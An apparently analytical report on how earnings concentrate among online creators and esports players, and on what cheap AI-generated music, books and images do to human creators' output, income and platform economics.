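One year's earnings also can't show whether the same people stay at the top. Suppose one of 100 singers earns $1 million each year and the others earn $10,000 each. The top singer receives about half of the year's income. Over ten years, one singer still receives about half of the total if the same person is always at the top, but nobody receives more than about 5.5% if the top earner is different each year.

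Houssard and colleagues found that Twitch's top ranks were fairly stable. About 13% of the top 1,000 streamers dropped out of that group from one week to the next, compared with about 65% in a similar ranking of software projects on GitHub. Spotify reports that eight in ten artists who first generated $100,000 in 2022 have stayed above that level every year since, according to Blunt Magazine. But Spotify's total payments have been growing, which makes it easier to stay above a fixed sum than to keep a rank.

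### A creator middle class?

The number of creators with moderate earnings can grow even while most of the money goes to a few. On Spotify, about 19,100 artists generated between $10,000 and $100,000 in 2017, and about 67,300 did in 2025. The increase is large even after accounting for American inflation of roughly 30% over those years. Some of it came from listeners who moved to Spotify from CDs, downloads and rival services, so the total number of musicians earning a moderate living may have grown much less.

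Spotify also points to the artist ranked 100,000th, whose royalties rose from about $350 in 2015 to $7,300 in 2025. This artist is in the top 1% of everyone who has uploaded a track, so is not typical. The 2025 sum is too small to live on in a rich country, but the artist may earn more elsewhere, since Spotify estimates that it accounts for only about 30% of recorded music revenue.

The number of Patreon creators in the study rose from 72,705 in 2021 to 100,650 in 2024, but median earnings fell in all six groups. Among creators linked to YouTube, the median fell from $53 to $43 a month as the group more than doubled. About 3,400 of them earned more than $53 in 2021, and about 7,200 earned more than $43 in 2024. There were probably more creators in the middle of the range, which Strauss and colleagues call a middle class, though these creators would need another source of income to live on.

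YouTube will make it harder for small channels to earn anything from advertising. Rijo reports that from February 2027 a channel will need 10 million qualifying views a month to share in the revenue from Shorts, YouTube's short videos. New applicants for advertising revenue on longer videos will need 8,000 hours of watch time, double the previous requirement. These rules could reduce the number of creators with small or moderate earnings even if their audiences keep growing.

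## What esports players earn

Esports, or organised video game competition, is a useful comparison with online creators because match results decide a player's rank and organisers announce the prizes beforehand. Earnings are still very unequal. Marketplace's *There's big money in esports, but what happens to players* (2025) describes about 50 people competing in Birmingham, England, for hundreds of thousands of dollars at Rocket League, a game in which cars play football. The public prize records in Esports Earnings' *Overall Esports Stats For May 2025* (2025) list 2,307 people who won money at Rocket League that month, an average of $417 each.

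### Prizes, salaries, sponsorship and streaming

Players can earn prize money, team salaries, sponsorship fees and streaming income. Quartz's *How esports became big business* reports that advertising and sponsorship brought in most of the industry's revenue in 2019, and that salaries were low for professional sport. The best players earn salaries of six figures or more, according to Robb Report's *Meet The Teenage Gamers Raking In Millions*.

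A salary protects a player against a bad season, but many players don't have a secure one. For *Game over too soon*, Kang and Kim (2025) interviewed ten people in South Korean esports, including players, coaches and managers. The interviewees described deals outside the leading teams that were sometimes only verbal and guaranteed little or no pay. Salaries also depend on sponsors. According to a press release carried by Fortune (2026), European teams' salaries are rising faster than their revenue, while some large companies are cutting their sponsorship.

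Prize money is the only part of esports players' income with a detailed public record. Prize figures leave out much of what top players earn, and they can overstate what other players take home if a team keeps a share.

### Who wins the prize money

Esports Earnings compiles its records from public tournament results. The table shows its figures for April, May, June and July 2025.

| Month | Prize winners | Total prizes | Mean | Median |
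|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 3,600 | $10.1 million | $2,811 | $300 |
| May | 5,185 | $12.2 million | $2,359 | $200 |
| June | 3,829 | $7.5 million | $1,953 | $240 |
| July | 1,867 | $15.3 million | $8,215 | $684 |

The July totals for each game set a minimum for the best-paid players' share of prize money. In League of Legends, Dota 2, Apex Legends, Valorant and Fatal Fury, 356 players won $11.25 million. They were 19% of the month's prize winners and won 73% of the money, so the best-paid 19% across all games must have won at least 73%. By the same reasoning, the best-paid 8% won at least half.

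Earnings look more unequal over one month than over a whole year, because different players win in different months. Kang and Kim used the same website's records to count nearly 30,000 active players in 2019, who shared more than $250 million. The average was a little over $8,300 per player, before subtracting any team's share or the cost of travel.

All these figures leave out people who never won a prize, so they overstate what the typical contestant wins. If at least half of the people who entered July's tournaments won nothing, the median contestant won nothing, rather than $684. According to Robb Report, about 40 million people tried to qualify for the 2019 Fortnite World Cup, which had a top prize of $3 million. Most of them probably played for fun and gave up little.

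Research samples can make players look richer still. Bizcommunity reports that the 100 leading games had paid $1.72 billion to 131,543 players by 2024, or about $13,000 per player over a career. Kang and Kim could confirm the ages of only 15,021 players, and those born between 1998 and 2002 had won $109,118 on average. That average is probably higher because the ages of well-known players are easier to find.

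Success also depends on where people live. Parshakov and Zavertiaeva compared countries and estimated that 1% more income per head goes with 2.2% more prize money per head. If that relationship held over larger gaps, a country twice as rich would win about 4.6 times as much per person. This suggests that esports is harder to enter from a poor country than the low price of a game implies, though the comparison doesn't show why richer countries win more.

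### How steeply prizes rise

Coates and Parshakov (2016), in *Team vs. Individual Tournaments*, studied prizes from 1999 to 2014. They used a regression on 17,435 observations to estimate how much each of the top seven places paid compared with eighth, allowing for differences between games, countries and years.

At in-person tournaments, first place paid about 7.1 times as much as eighth, second 3.3 times, third 1.8 times and fourth 1.6 times. At online tournaments, which were usually smaller, first place paid 2.7 times as much as eighth and second 1.25 times, and the lower places did not differ reliably.

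These estimates exclude the 39% of tournaments in the sample that gave everything to the winner, most of which had small prize pools. Larger tournaments tended to divide their money more evenly. Even so, The International, the annual Dota 2 championship, gave 44% of its pool to the winning team in 2018, compared with 9.5% at football's World Cup that year.

Coates and Parshakov infer that players dislike risk. In Sherwin Rosen's theory of knockout tournaments, players who don't mind risk need an especially large prize gap only between first and second, while players who dislike risk need the gap to widen with every step up in rank. The estimates only roughly fit the second pattern, because the gap between fourth and third is smaller than the gap between fifth and fourth. The inference also depends on organisers setting prizes to get the most effort from players, but an organiser might instead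 want a large first prize for publicity.

There is some evidence that players perform better when prizes are more unequal. In *Online Versus Offline eSports Tournaments*, Shenkman, Molodchik and Parshakov (2025) found this effect on individual performance in tournaments of the shooting game Counter-Strike, though it was weaker online.

### Larger prizes attract more players

Ward and Harmon (2019), in *ESport Superstars*, found that larger top prizes drew amateurs into the professional ranks, as contest models predict. Prize money totaled $113 million in 2017, but only a few hundred players out of tens of thousands earned enough to play full-time. An equal split among 20,000 players would have given each $5,650.

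Ward and Harmon also found that many players left soon after turning professional, once they learned how good they were. Leaving early limits what each unsuccessful player gives up, but the total across players can still be large if new players keep replacing those who leave.

### The rise and fall of The International

Since 2013, Valve, which develops Dota 2, has added a quarter of the revenue from certain in-game purchases to the prize pool of The International.

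| Year | Prize pool |
|---|---|
| 2018 | $25.5 million |
| 2019 | $34.3 million |
| 2021 | $40.0 million |
| 2022 | $18.9 million |
| 2024 | At most $2.7 million |
| 2026 | About $3.2 million |

The 2024 figure is the total that Esports Earnings recorded for all Dota 2 tournaments in September, the month of the championship. Dexter (2026) reports in *Российская команда Team Spirit в рекордный третий раз выиграла чемпионат мира* that the winning team's 2026 prize was $3.2 million, but BFM.ru reports about $1.5 million in *Team Spirit в третий раз выиграла The International по Dota 2* (2026). The $3.2 million is probably the whole prize pool, because $1.5 million would be 47% of it, close to the 45% that the winners received in 2021.

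Team Spirit took first place in the same game in both years, earning $18.2 million for its first title and about a twelfth as much for its latest.

Other Dota 2 prizes have fallen too. Linea Laterale's *2024 Esports Prize Pools* attributes most of a 28% drop in the game's total prize money for 2024 to the Riyadh Masters, which cut its pool from $15 million to $5 million. In July 2026, *BLAST Slam Prize Pool Slashed To $750K* (Max, 2026) reported a cut at another leading series.

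The Esports World Cup has become the richest event. *فيصل بن بندر* (2026), in the Saudi sports newspaper الرياضية, reports that the 2026 edition had 25 tournaments and more than 2,000 players competing for over $75 million. Some of that money goes directly to clubs, including $7 million for the best overall club (Takahashi, 2026, *AG.AL claims $7M club championship for best overall team after 7 weeks*). Houston Press puts all esports prizes in 2025 at $270 million, of which the Esports World Cup paid $70 million, or about a quarter.

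### Who controls the prizes

An esports game's publisher owns the game and can change its rules or stop supporting its tournaments. Kang and Kim contrast this with traditional sports, where the companies that make the equipment don't govern the competition. A footballer whose league closes can look for another because nobody owns football, but a Dota 2 player might have to learn a different game if the publisher withdrew.

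Prize money can fall quickly. Front Office Sports reports that Fortnite's prize money fell from $71.59 million in 2019 to $7.88 million in 2020. The pandemic contributed by stopping live events, so the publisher's preferences don't fully explain the cut. Game Industry Library says the professional scene for Heroes of the Storm collapsed abruptly.

Crowdfunding depends on the publisher as well as the fans, because the publisher decides what to sell and how much of the revenue to share. If the publisher shares a quarter of sales, a $40 million prize pool requires up to $160 million of purchases.

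State money depends less on sales. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund has committed $38 billion to esports through its company Savvy Games Group, according to the press release in Fortune. The fund can pay for prizes that audiences wouldn't support, but a change in government priorities could end them even if the games remained popular. Plans have already changed at short notice. In April the press release still placed the 2026 Esports World Cup in Riyadh, but the event took place in Paris, where the Saudi crown prince appeared at the closing ceremony (Tusing, 2026, *Cristiano Ronaldo leads star-studded turnout at Esports World Cup finale in Paris*).

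In welfare terms, a smaller prize is mostly a transfer, because the sponsor or the fans keep the money. The real loss is the time players have already spent training for the larger prize.

### Careers of two or three years

Among the players in Kang and Kim's sample, the average career lasted 3.4 years, and most players left in their first or second year. The average fell from almost five years for players born between 1986 and 1990 to 2.87 years for those born between 1998 and 2002, and to 2.13 years for those born later.

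Part of this decline is because many younger players were still competing when the data ended in 2023. Kang and Kim allowed for this with survival analysis, which includes unfinished careers without treating them as over. They still estimated that fewer than 20% of the youngest group remained active by their fourth year. They measured careers from a player's first recorded tournament to the last, which leaves out years of practice before any success. Many aspiring professionals already practise for ten hours a day at 15.

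Total prize money peaks at age 21.5, partly because so many players are about that age. In *Demographic and Economic Analysis of Esports*, Newham and Fry (2025) compared each player's earnings at different ages for 846 players from 65 countries. They found that earnings peaked in the mid-twenties, declined in the mid-thirties and rose again after 35. They attribute the late rise to a few stars, and older players did best in strategic games such as StarCraft and chess. The late rise is therefore a poor guide to what most players could earn by staying in esports.

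Short careers also make lifetime winnings look less generous. Players born between 1998 and 2002, an unusually successful group, won an average of $109,118, or about $38,000 for each year of their careers.

### Prize rank and audience size

A recommender can affect how many people find a player's stream, and sponsors pay to reach those people. Quartz gives the example of Shroud, a former Counter-Strike professional who became better known for his streaming income than for his earnings from playing.

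Tournaments also use creators to find viewers. الرياضية's *«الرياضات الإلكترونية» تطلق برنامج شركاء البث المباشر* (2026) reports that 3,500 creators helped broadcast the 2025 Esports World Cup on their own channels. The organisers set aside $2 million in rewards for 2026 and hoped to recruit 5,000 creators, which would average $400 each. Creators may benefit mainly from the audience, whose size depends partly on how platforms rank the streams.

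Prize money doesn't closely follow audience size, at least across games. Game Industry Library lists Counter-Strike among five games that account for 70% of viewing hours. Yet in July 2025, 549 Counter-Strike players shared $897,000, while 16 players of the fighting game Fatal Fury shared $1 million. These figures cover only one month, and prize money and audience size match better for League of Legends. It paid the most prize money that July and drew the largest audience at the 2026 Esports World Cup, according to *EWC 2026 Viewership Recap* (Chiam, 2026), which was published three weeks before the event ended.

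The prize records contain no audience figures for individual players, so they can't show whether the best players are also the most watched. A study of Counter-Strike by Petr Parshakov suggests that audience size doesn't depend on skill alone. Sports Litigation Alert's *Study Finds Gender Disparities in Esports Viewership and Prize Money* (2026) reports that women received fewer views and less prize money than men, even after Parshakov accounted for performance. The finding doesn't show how much of the difference came from viewers' preferences, organisers' decisions or recommenders.

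### How far the comparison extends to creators

Like esports players, creators depend on a company that can change the rules, as YouTube did when it set new requirements for sharing advertising revenue. Figures on creators' earnings also tend to omit people who tried and earned nothing.

Creators have a harder time than esports players finding out how good they are. A player who keeps losing to others of the same rank has fairly clear evidence of their skill. A creator with few views can't easily tell whether people disliked the work or the recommender showed it to hardly anyone. Creators might therefore keep trying longer than players do, although Ward and Harmon's evidence covers only esports.

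New creators can also win audiences that nobody served before, whereas a tournament has one first place however many people enter. If automation sent many more people into esports, prize pools would grow only if fans, publishers or sponsors chose to pay more. This is conjecture, but The International's prize pool fell by more than 90% while teams still competed for the same title.

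## What cheap AI-made content does to human creators

One person with AI tools can publish thousands of songs or hundreds of novels, so human creators can face more competition for the same audience even if no more people enter the market. The tools can also cut human creators' own costs, and work that buyers know came from a human might become more valuable. Whether human creators gain or lose overall depends largely on how much AI-made work reaches an audience and whether people can tell who made it.

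### Cheaper entry, same audience

Catovic (2026), in *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets*, models a market where people have a total of A hours of attention to give. Each producer pays k to enter and earns p for each hour of attention. All products are equally good, so if there are B producers, each receives A/(B + z) hours. Here z stands for the pull of everything else people could do, counted as if it were a number of rival products. Producers keep entering until revenue only just covers the entry cost:

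p × A/(B + z) = k, which gives B = pA/k − z.

Suppose people have 1 million hours to give, an hour earns $1, and z is zero.

| Entry cost | Producers | Average attention | Revenue per producer | Total spent on entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 hours | $1,000 | $1 million |
| $100 | 10,000 | 100 hours | $100 | $1 million |
| $10 | 100,000 | 10 hours | $10 | $1 million |

Profit is zero in every row. If the entry cost includes the value of the producer's time, producers still do as well as they would have done elsewhere. But competition dissipates all the rent, as in a contest with free entry, so making entry a hundred times cheaper leaves producers no better off on average.

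A bigger audience doesn't help the average producer either. If people had 2 million hours to give, twice as many producers would enter and each would get the same attention as before, k/p. Catovic uses this result to answer the objection that AI assistants could stretch people's attention by sorting through products for them.

Producers whose costs don't fall are the worst off. A singer who still spends $1,000 on a recording when everyone else spends $10 would bring in $10 and lose $990. To break even, the singer would need 100 times the average rival's audience, or listeners who pay far more per hour.

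Catovic, who applies the paper to people who build software, describes it as mainly a synthesis of known ideas, including free entry, superstar effects and preferential attachment. Some of the paper's details are weak. For example, if z is 500, cutting the entry cost from $1,000 to $10 reduces the share of time people spend on everything else from 50% to 0.5%, as if they would give up other activities for more copies of what they already had.

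The paper also simulates producers of unequal quality and finds that attention becomes more concentrated when popularity brings further popularity. The direction of this effect is plausible, but the reported numbers don't fit the model. Without this feedback, the model's formula gives the top 1% of producers about 9% of attention, whereas the paper reports 4.8%.

Catovic's proof that too many producers enter has a more serious gap, because it is based only on the producers' joint profit. By that measure, the best number of producers in the example above would be one. Whether 100,000 producers are too many depends on how much the audience gains from more choice.

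### When audiences gain

Two models try to include the audience's side. Yukun Zhang worked on both, so they are not independent support for each other.

Zhang (2024), in *The Influence of Generative AI on Content Platforms*, assumes that AI can supply unlimited content at almost no cost. A user's satisfaction with content of quality q is

θ ln(q) − (δ/2)q²,

where θ measures how much the user cares about quality and δ measures information overload. Zhang concludes that total welfare rises if AI-made content is good and overload is low. But the formula ties overload to quality instead of volume. Taken literally, it means that users dislike anything better than √(θ/δ), however little of it there is.

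Zhang also ran a simulation in which human creators, AI creators and consumers responded to one another. Many human creators left after the AI creators entered. Consumers' satisfaction rose at first, because they had more choice, and then fell as good work became harder to find.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, model overload more sensibly. Each user loses β ln(1 + ηD), where D is the volume of AI-made content, η scales it, and β measures how much clutter bothers people. Users who buy only human work also bear this loss because they must search through the same clutter.

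The 2026 model caps the quality of AI-made work, and the simulations set that cap at 65% of the human level. This leaves a gap in the middle of the market. Suppose AI work of quality 65 costs $5 to make, human work costs $100, and buyers pay $5 for each point of quality. A creator who can reach 70 without AI could charge $25 more than the price of AI-made work, but would spend $95 more to make it. Working without AI pays only for someone who can reach at least 84, so nobody supplies work between 65 and 84.

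In one simulation of 1,000 consumers, the arrival of AI-made content raised the share who bought anything from 14% to 48% and roughly quadrupled consumers' total gain. Human creators lost some buyers and cut their prices from 2.32 to 2.00, which together imply a 23% fall in their revenue. The paper reports that average prices fell by 72.3%, but its figures for prices and sales imply a fall of about 42%.

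The effect on welfare depends on β. When β is 0.5, welfare keeps rising as AI-made content spreads. At somewhat higher values, welfare rises and then falls, and from 2.5 upwards, further growth in AI-made content reduces it sharply.

Another simulation followed 50 human creators over 200 periods. Almost all of them left the market before it recovered, and about 18% of the original number survived. The 18% is not a forecast, because Zhang and Zhang searched for settings under which some humans would survive. The cap on AI quality is also an assumption. If AI could match the best human work, humans in this model would have no protected place at the top unless buyers cared who made the work.

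### Uploads are not audiences

The French streaming service Deezer publishes the most detailed figures on AI-made music. It received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in early 2025. By April 2026 the number had reached 75,000 a day, or 44% of all uploads, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). By October it was nearly 90,000 a day, which was more than half of all uploads on peak days.

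These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports on Deezer's behalf that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If 85% are fraudulent now, real people's listening to AI-made tracks is only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

That share is small partly because Deezer keeps detected AI tracks out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists. Listening could be higher on services that recommend these tracks. Of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57% already had at least one AI-generated track in their playlists, though this figure doesn't measure how often they play such music.

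In Zhang and Zhang's model, every AI-made item makes searching harder, whether or not anyone sees it. But when a recommender hides most uploads, the hidden ones don't get in listeners' way, so a large number of uploads doesn't by itself show that listeners are worse off.

### More books, mostly little read

In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), Reimers and Waldfogel measured the supply of ebooks on Amazon and how much people used them. Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 in early 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. They ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through an AI detector, which flagged AI text in almost none of the books from before 2023 but in more than 60% of new ones during 2025.

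The researchers measured quality mainly by the number of reader ratings, after checking that ratings track sales. Within the same category and month, books with AI text attracted about 61% fewer ratings. Much of this gap exists because less successful authors were more likely to use AI. Among books by the same author, the gap was just over a third as large. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

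Average quality fell, but readers don't choose books at random. If releases triple, the 600th-best book of the month can be better than the 600th-best used to be, even if most of the added books are poor. The study found this improvement in the middle of the market but not among the top 200 books released in each category each month, so AI had not produced more of the books that people read most.

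Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025. In January 2026, they predicted an eventual gain of a quarter to a half, but the newest version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, says only that the gain was modest. Their method can't detect a loss from clutter, because it assumes every extra book adds at least a little value and leaves out the effort of searching.

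### What happened to human creators' output and income

Authors who were publishing before AI writing tools arrived have released more books since then, and their output without AI has held steady. Their earnings may still have fallen. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matched the full text of 14,419 self-published novels to daily Amazon sales. Books in which AI wrote more than a quarter of the text made up 20% of titles and 12% of sales. These books' share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026.

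The number of books selling in each quarter grew 19-fold over the period, while revenue grew ninefold. These multiples exaggerate the crowding, because the sample includes only books published since January 2023 and so starts almost empty. A fairer comparison counts each book's revenue from pre-orders to 90 days after release. By this measure, revenue per book fell in seven of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases, even for books with no detected AI text. It rose by 35% in the eighth, which covers fantasy and horror and is where AI text appeared latest.

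Competition from AI would produce that pattern, but the study is observational, and genres could have diverged for other reasons. If AI was the cause, part of the human authors' lost income is business stealing.

Evidence from Pixiv, a Japanese website for anime and manga art, comes closer to isolating the cause. NovelAI, an image generator that suited this style, launched in October 2022. It made single pictures well but couldn't keep a character consistent from one panel to the next, so AI soon accounted for 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used comic artists as a comparison group.

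Illustrators who didn't use AI uploaded 10.1% fewer works after the launch, relative to comic artists. The fall was 14.3% among those who linked to a commercial website. Each illustration also received fewer bookmarks, the site's measure of interest. Both uploads and bookmarks fell most for the characters and series that AI users copied most. The illustrators facing the heaviest AI competition moved away from the themes AI users favoured and drew characters from a wider range of series.

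The study measures output and attention, not income. It also covers an image generator from 2022, so current tools could have larger effects, including on comics.

Goldberg and Lam (2025) found a similar loss of human work in a large image marketplace, but the quality and variety of the images on sale increased, so buyers can gain from a change that drives human creators out.

### When humans use the tools too

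A creator who cuts costs before anyone else can gain a lot. In Catovic's example, if one of the 1,000 producers could make the same product for $10 instead of $1,000, that producer would earn a profit of $990, but the profit would disappear once everyone could do it.

Some authors produce much more with AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues identified 385 pen names that kept releasing books with substantial AI text after a first one, and 287 of them increased their monthly output. The most successful brought in $1.7 million from eight titles, before Amazon took its share. On Pixiv, however, fewer than 0.5% of established artists took up AI tools, so most of the gains from cheaper production probably went to newcomers.

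Making content easier to produce can also reduce its quality. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which AI helped professional illustrators produce a decent picture quickly but made further effort less rewarding. Many stopped early and accepted a worse final result. That may have been sensible, since the time they saved has value, but it does little to help a creator stand out from AI-made work.

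### Synthetic performers and automated listeners

The Star reports that AI-generated bands draw millions of streams on Spotify without telling listeners how the music was made. In publishing, Chakrabarty and colleagues cite an author known as "Coral Hart", who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies. That is about 250 copies per book, too few to pay an author for months of writing but enough to make a profit on a book that costs almost nothing to produce.

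A creator who uses multiple identities could also get around rules meant to stop one creator from crowding out others. For example, Spotify's Release Radar includes one song per artist per week, so a creator with 21 invented artists could get 21 places.

Fraudsters go further and use bots to fake streams. Apple Music and several other services divide royalties by share of streams, as Spotify does, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). Suppose a service has $1 million to pay for 100 million genuine streams. If a fraudster's bots add 3 million streams that nobody hears, the fraudster collects about $29,000, and everyone else's royalties fall by about 3%.

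In September 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged the musician Michael Smith with fraud for allegedly using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times, which they said earned him more than $10 million in royalties. They quoted an email in which Smith calculated that 1,040 automated accounts, each playing about 636 songs, would produce 661,440 streams a day. At half a cent per stream, that comes to about $1.2 million a year.

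The AI-made songs were useful to the scheme even if nobody would have chosen to hear them, because a billion plays would look suspicious on one unknown song but not spread over a huge catalogue. Spotify now makes this harder by requiring a track to have at least 1,000 streams a year to earn royalties. The streams in Smith's calculation, spread evenly over 300,000 songs, would give each song only about 800 a year.

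Platforms' rules on AI-made work differ widely:

| Platform | Current rules |
|---|---|
| Deezer | Labels fully AI-generated music, leaves it out of recommendations and withholds royalties from fraudulent streams |
| Amazon | Requires authors to disclose AI-generated text to the company, but doesn't tell buyers; limits how many books an author can upload per day |
| Pixiv | Asks creators to mark AI-generated work and uses software to check |

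By the end of 2026, Deezer plans to let users remove AI-made music from their search results. It has also announced that it will delete tracks that are linked to fraud or have gone unplayed for several months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*).

### Can labels preserve a human premium?

Imas's experiments with art prints suggest that buyers value exclusivity more in human work than in AI work. An online creator can benefit from this preference only if buyers can identify human work. In a blind test that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of people couldn't distinguish two AI-generated songs from a human-made one. Human musicians therefore depend on labels that disclose how a song was made, or on a reputation listeners already trust.

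Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 80% of 9,000 people in eight countries want AI-made music labelled. But only 41% of those who use streaming services would filter it out, and 61% would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. Respondents gave up nothing by stating these preferences, and Deezer has an interest in demand for labels because it sells its detection technology to other companies.

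A human-made label also loses value as AI-made songs become more common, because detectors miss some of them. Suppose a listener would pay $1 extra for a song that is certainly human-made, and half of all songs are AI-made. A detector catches 95% of the AI songs and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. About 95% of the unflagged songs are then human-made, so the listener would pay about 95 cents extra for one. If AI-made songs rise to 90% of the total, only about 69% of the unflagged songs are human-made, and the premium falls to about 69 cents.

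AI-written text is even harder to detect, because authors can edit it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in readers' reviews, notes that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced. Buyers may also disagree about what counts as human-made. In Deezer's survey, 45% accepted a favourite artist using AI to produce, mix or master a track, while 54% objected to a full track made with little human involvement.

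Even an accurate label might not raise musicians' pay much. A streaming subscriber can't pay more for a human song, so any extra pay has to come from more plays. If every AI stream on Deezer went to a human artist instead, human artists would get at most about 3% more streams. Most of those AI streams are fraudulent and earn nothing.

Books are priced individually, so a premium for human authorship could show up more directly in their prices. But none of the novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied disclosed whether they contained AI text, and Amazon doesn't show readers what authors tell it about their use of AI. Current sales therefore can't show what readers would pay for proof of a human author. In 2026, the publisher Hachette canceled a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, after an independent analysis found that AI had written most of it, which suggests human authorship matters to at least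 some publishers.

Zhang and Zhang propose labeling verified humans so that buyers could search a separate, uncluttered part of the market. Their model assumes the label works. The technology they suggest, proof of personhood, shows that an account belongs to a real person, but that person can still upload a song that AI wrote.

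## Who captures the gains

Once every creator has the same tools, cheaper production doesn't leave the average creator better off, so any lasting gain must go to someone else. Tracing a payment from an advertiser or subscriber to the people competing for it shows who keeps the money and how much of it is spent on competing.

### Where $100 goes

YouTube pays creators 55% of net revenue from advertisements on their longer videos. Creators get 70% of what fans pay them directly, for example through channel memberships. For short videos, YouTube pools the advertising money and uses part of it to help pay for music. Creators then get 45% of the amount allocated to their views.

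Subscriptions bring creators a smaller share. Under terms YouTube has announced for February 2027, 30% of net revenue from its Premium subscription goes into a pool for creators, who receive 55% of the part their longer videos earn. For Premium Lite, a more basic subscription, the pool receives 60%. On music services, *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (2025) puts the share that reaches rightsholders at 65% to 70%.

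| Source of $100 | Creators receive |
|---|---|
| Fans' direct payments on YouTube | $70 |
| Music streaming | $65 to $70, shared with labels |
| Ads on longer YouTube videos | $55 |
| Premium Lite, if subscribers watch only longer videos | $33 |
| Premium, on the same assumption | $16.50 |

A smaller share doesn't have to mean a smaller payment. In its announcement, YouTube reports that creators earn more on average from a Premium subscriber than they did when the same person watched ads. The announcement also sets the threshold for sharing in revenue from short videos at 10 million views over 90 days, not the 10 million a month that Rijo reported.

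Creators still have costs to cover. Suppose 20 equally able people each spend $2 worth of time trying to build a channel, and one succeeds and attracts $100 of advertising. The figures in the table are invented, except for YouTube's share.

| | Amount | Left for the contestants |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | $100 | $100 |
| YouTube's share | $45 | $55 |
| Winner's manager | $5 | $50 |
| Winner's paid promotion | $5 | $45 |
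| Winner's production costs | $5 | $40 |
| Winner's time spent trying | $2 | $38 |
| The other 19 contestants' time | $38 | $0 |

The winner ends up $38 ahead and the other 19 contestants lose $2 each, so the group as a whole gains nothing. This outcome, called rent dissipation, is usual when equal contestants can enter freely.

A creator with an advantage can keep much more. Suppose one contestant already has followers and wins half the time. The newcomers now compete for an expected $20, so only ten enter, and they again gain nothing on average. The established creator can expect $20 for $2 worth of time. The $18 difference is a rent, meaning income above what it takes to keep someone in the market. Exceptional talent can have the same effect as an early start. Having little else to do can too, because someone whose time is worth only $1 elsewhere gains $1 on average from a contest in which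 other newcomers break even.

### Stars, ordinary creators and advertisers

If a singer who earns $1 million would still perform for $60,000, the other $940,000 is rent. How much rent a star can keep depends on how readily the audience would switch to someone nearly as good, and on how much platforms, labels and managers take. In 2025, 1,540 artists generated at least $2.86 billion in Spotify royalties. This is the best available figure, but it overstates their rent from Spotify because it measures revenue.

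Ordinary creators gain some income, enjoyment of the work and a chance of becoming a star, but new entrants limit all three. The median creator in the Patreon study earned $46 to $72 a month on Patreon, depending on the linked platform. Nobody recorded how many hours creators worked for that money, so it is uncertain whether the typical creator gains or loses overall.

An advertiser gains when the profit from extra sales exceeds the cost of the advertisement. Competition for the same viewers can raise the price until little of that gain remains. American advertisers spent $37 billion on creators in 2025, which suggests they expected at least that much in return, though some may have advertised just to avoid losing customers to rivals.

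### Platform owners and suppliers of AI

Platform owners earn money by bringing audiences, creators and advertisers together. The clearest measure of this income is the share of revenue they keep. YouTube keeps 45% of advertising revenue on longer videos, and Spotify keeps roughly one-third of its revenue. Neither share is profit, because it has to cover costs such as storing and delivering every YouTube video, including those that earn nothing.

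Competition limits a platform's share of the gains if creators and viewers can leave. A creator who leaves loses the followers who stay behind, so the threat of leaving is strongest when many would move together.

Automation could benefit platform owners by leaving contestants with fewer alternatives, though this is conjecture. In the example with 20 contestants, suppose automation closes off other careers and the value of the time each person gives up falls from $2 to $1. A $20 prize would then attract as many people as a $40 prize did before, so the platform could keep another $20 and still have as many creators to choose from. A rival platform might offer creators more, which would return some of that money to them.

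Suppliers of generative AI sell tools to people who make content. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites annual recurring revenue of $300 million for Suno, which generates music. That is less than 3% of what Spotify paid out in 2025, and Suno must cover computing and other costs from it. Freely downloadable music models limit what such companies can charge, and paying the musicians whose recordings were used for training could reduce the companies' profits further.

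### Charging for visibility

A platform that controls ranking can sell places near the top of its lists. Suppose first place brings a singer $10,000, second place brings $4,000, and two equally good singers compete. Each would pay up to $6,000 to be first, so bidding pushes the price to about $6,000. The winner keeps about $4,000, the same as the runner-up, and the platform collects the extra income from being first. Listeners gain nothing from the bidding because the singers are equally good.

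The platform can also change how much lower places are worth. If it redesigns the list so that second place brings only $1,000, it can charge about $9,000 for first place. This gives it a reason to reduce the reach of creators who don't pay. But listeners may leave if the list becomes less useful, and creators may leave if they can no longer make a living.

Spotify deducts its fee for Discovery Mode from royalties instead of billing artists. An artist who gives up 30% of the royalties on a song's promoted streams needs about 43% more of those streams to break even, because 0.7 × 1.43 is about 1. The first artists to join might get that increase, but they would lose their advantage if every competing song were enrolled.

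Selling visibility can also help listeners. Suppose one in five people who try Maya's song become regular listeners, compared with one in twenty for Leo's. A trial listener is then worth four times as much to Maya as to Leo, so she can outbid him, and more people discover a song they want to hear again. But this works only if Maya can pay in advance and the bids reflect how much listeners enjoy the music.

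### What is access worth to users?

Many services are free, so economists ask users how much money they would need to give one up. Their answers can be misleading when a service makes life worse for people who don't use it.

Suppose a student's social life is worth $100 a month to her when nobody has TikTok. If everyone else joins and she doesn't, she misses jokes and plans, and her social life is worth only $20. If she joins too, it is worth $70. She would have to be paid $50 a month to quit alone, so she appears to gain $50 from the app. Yet she would pay up to $30 a month for it to disappear for everyone.

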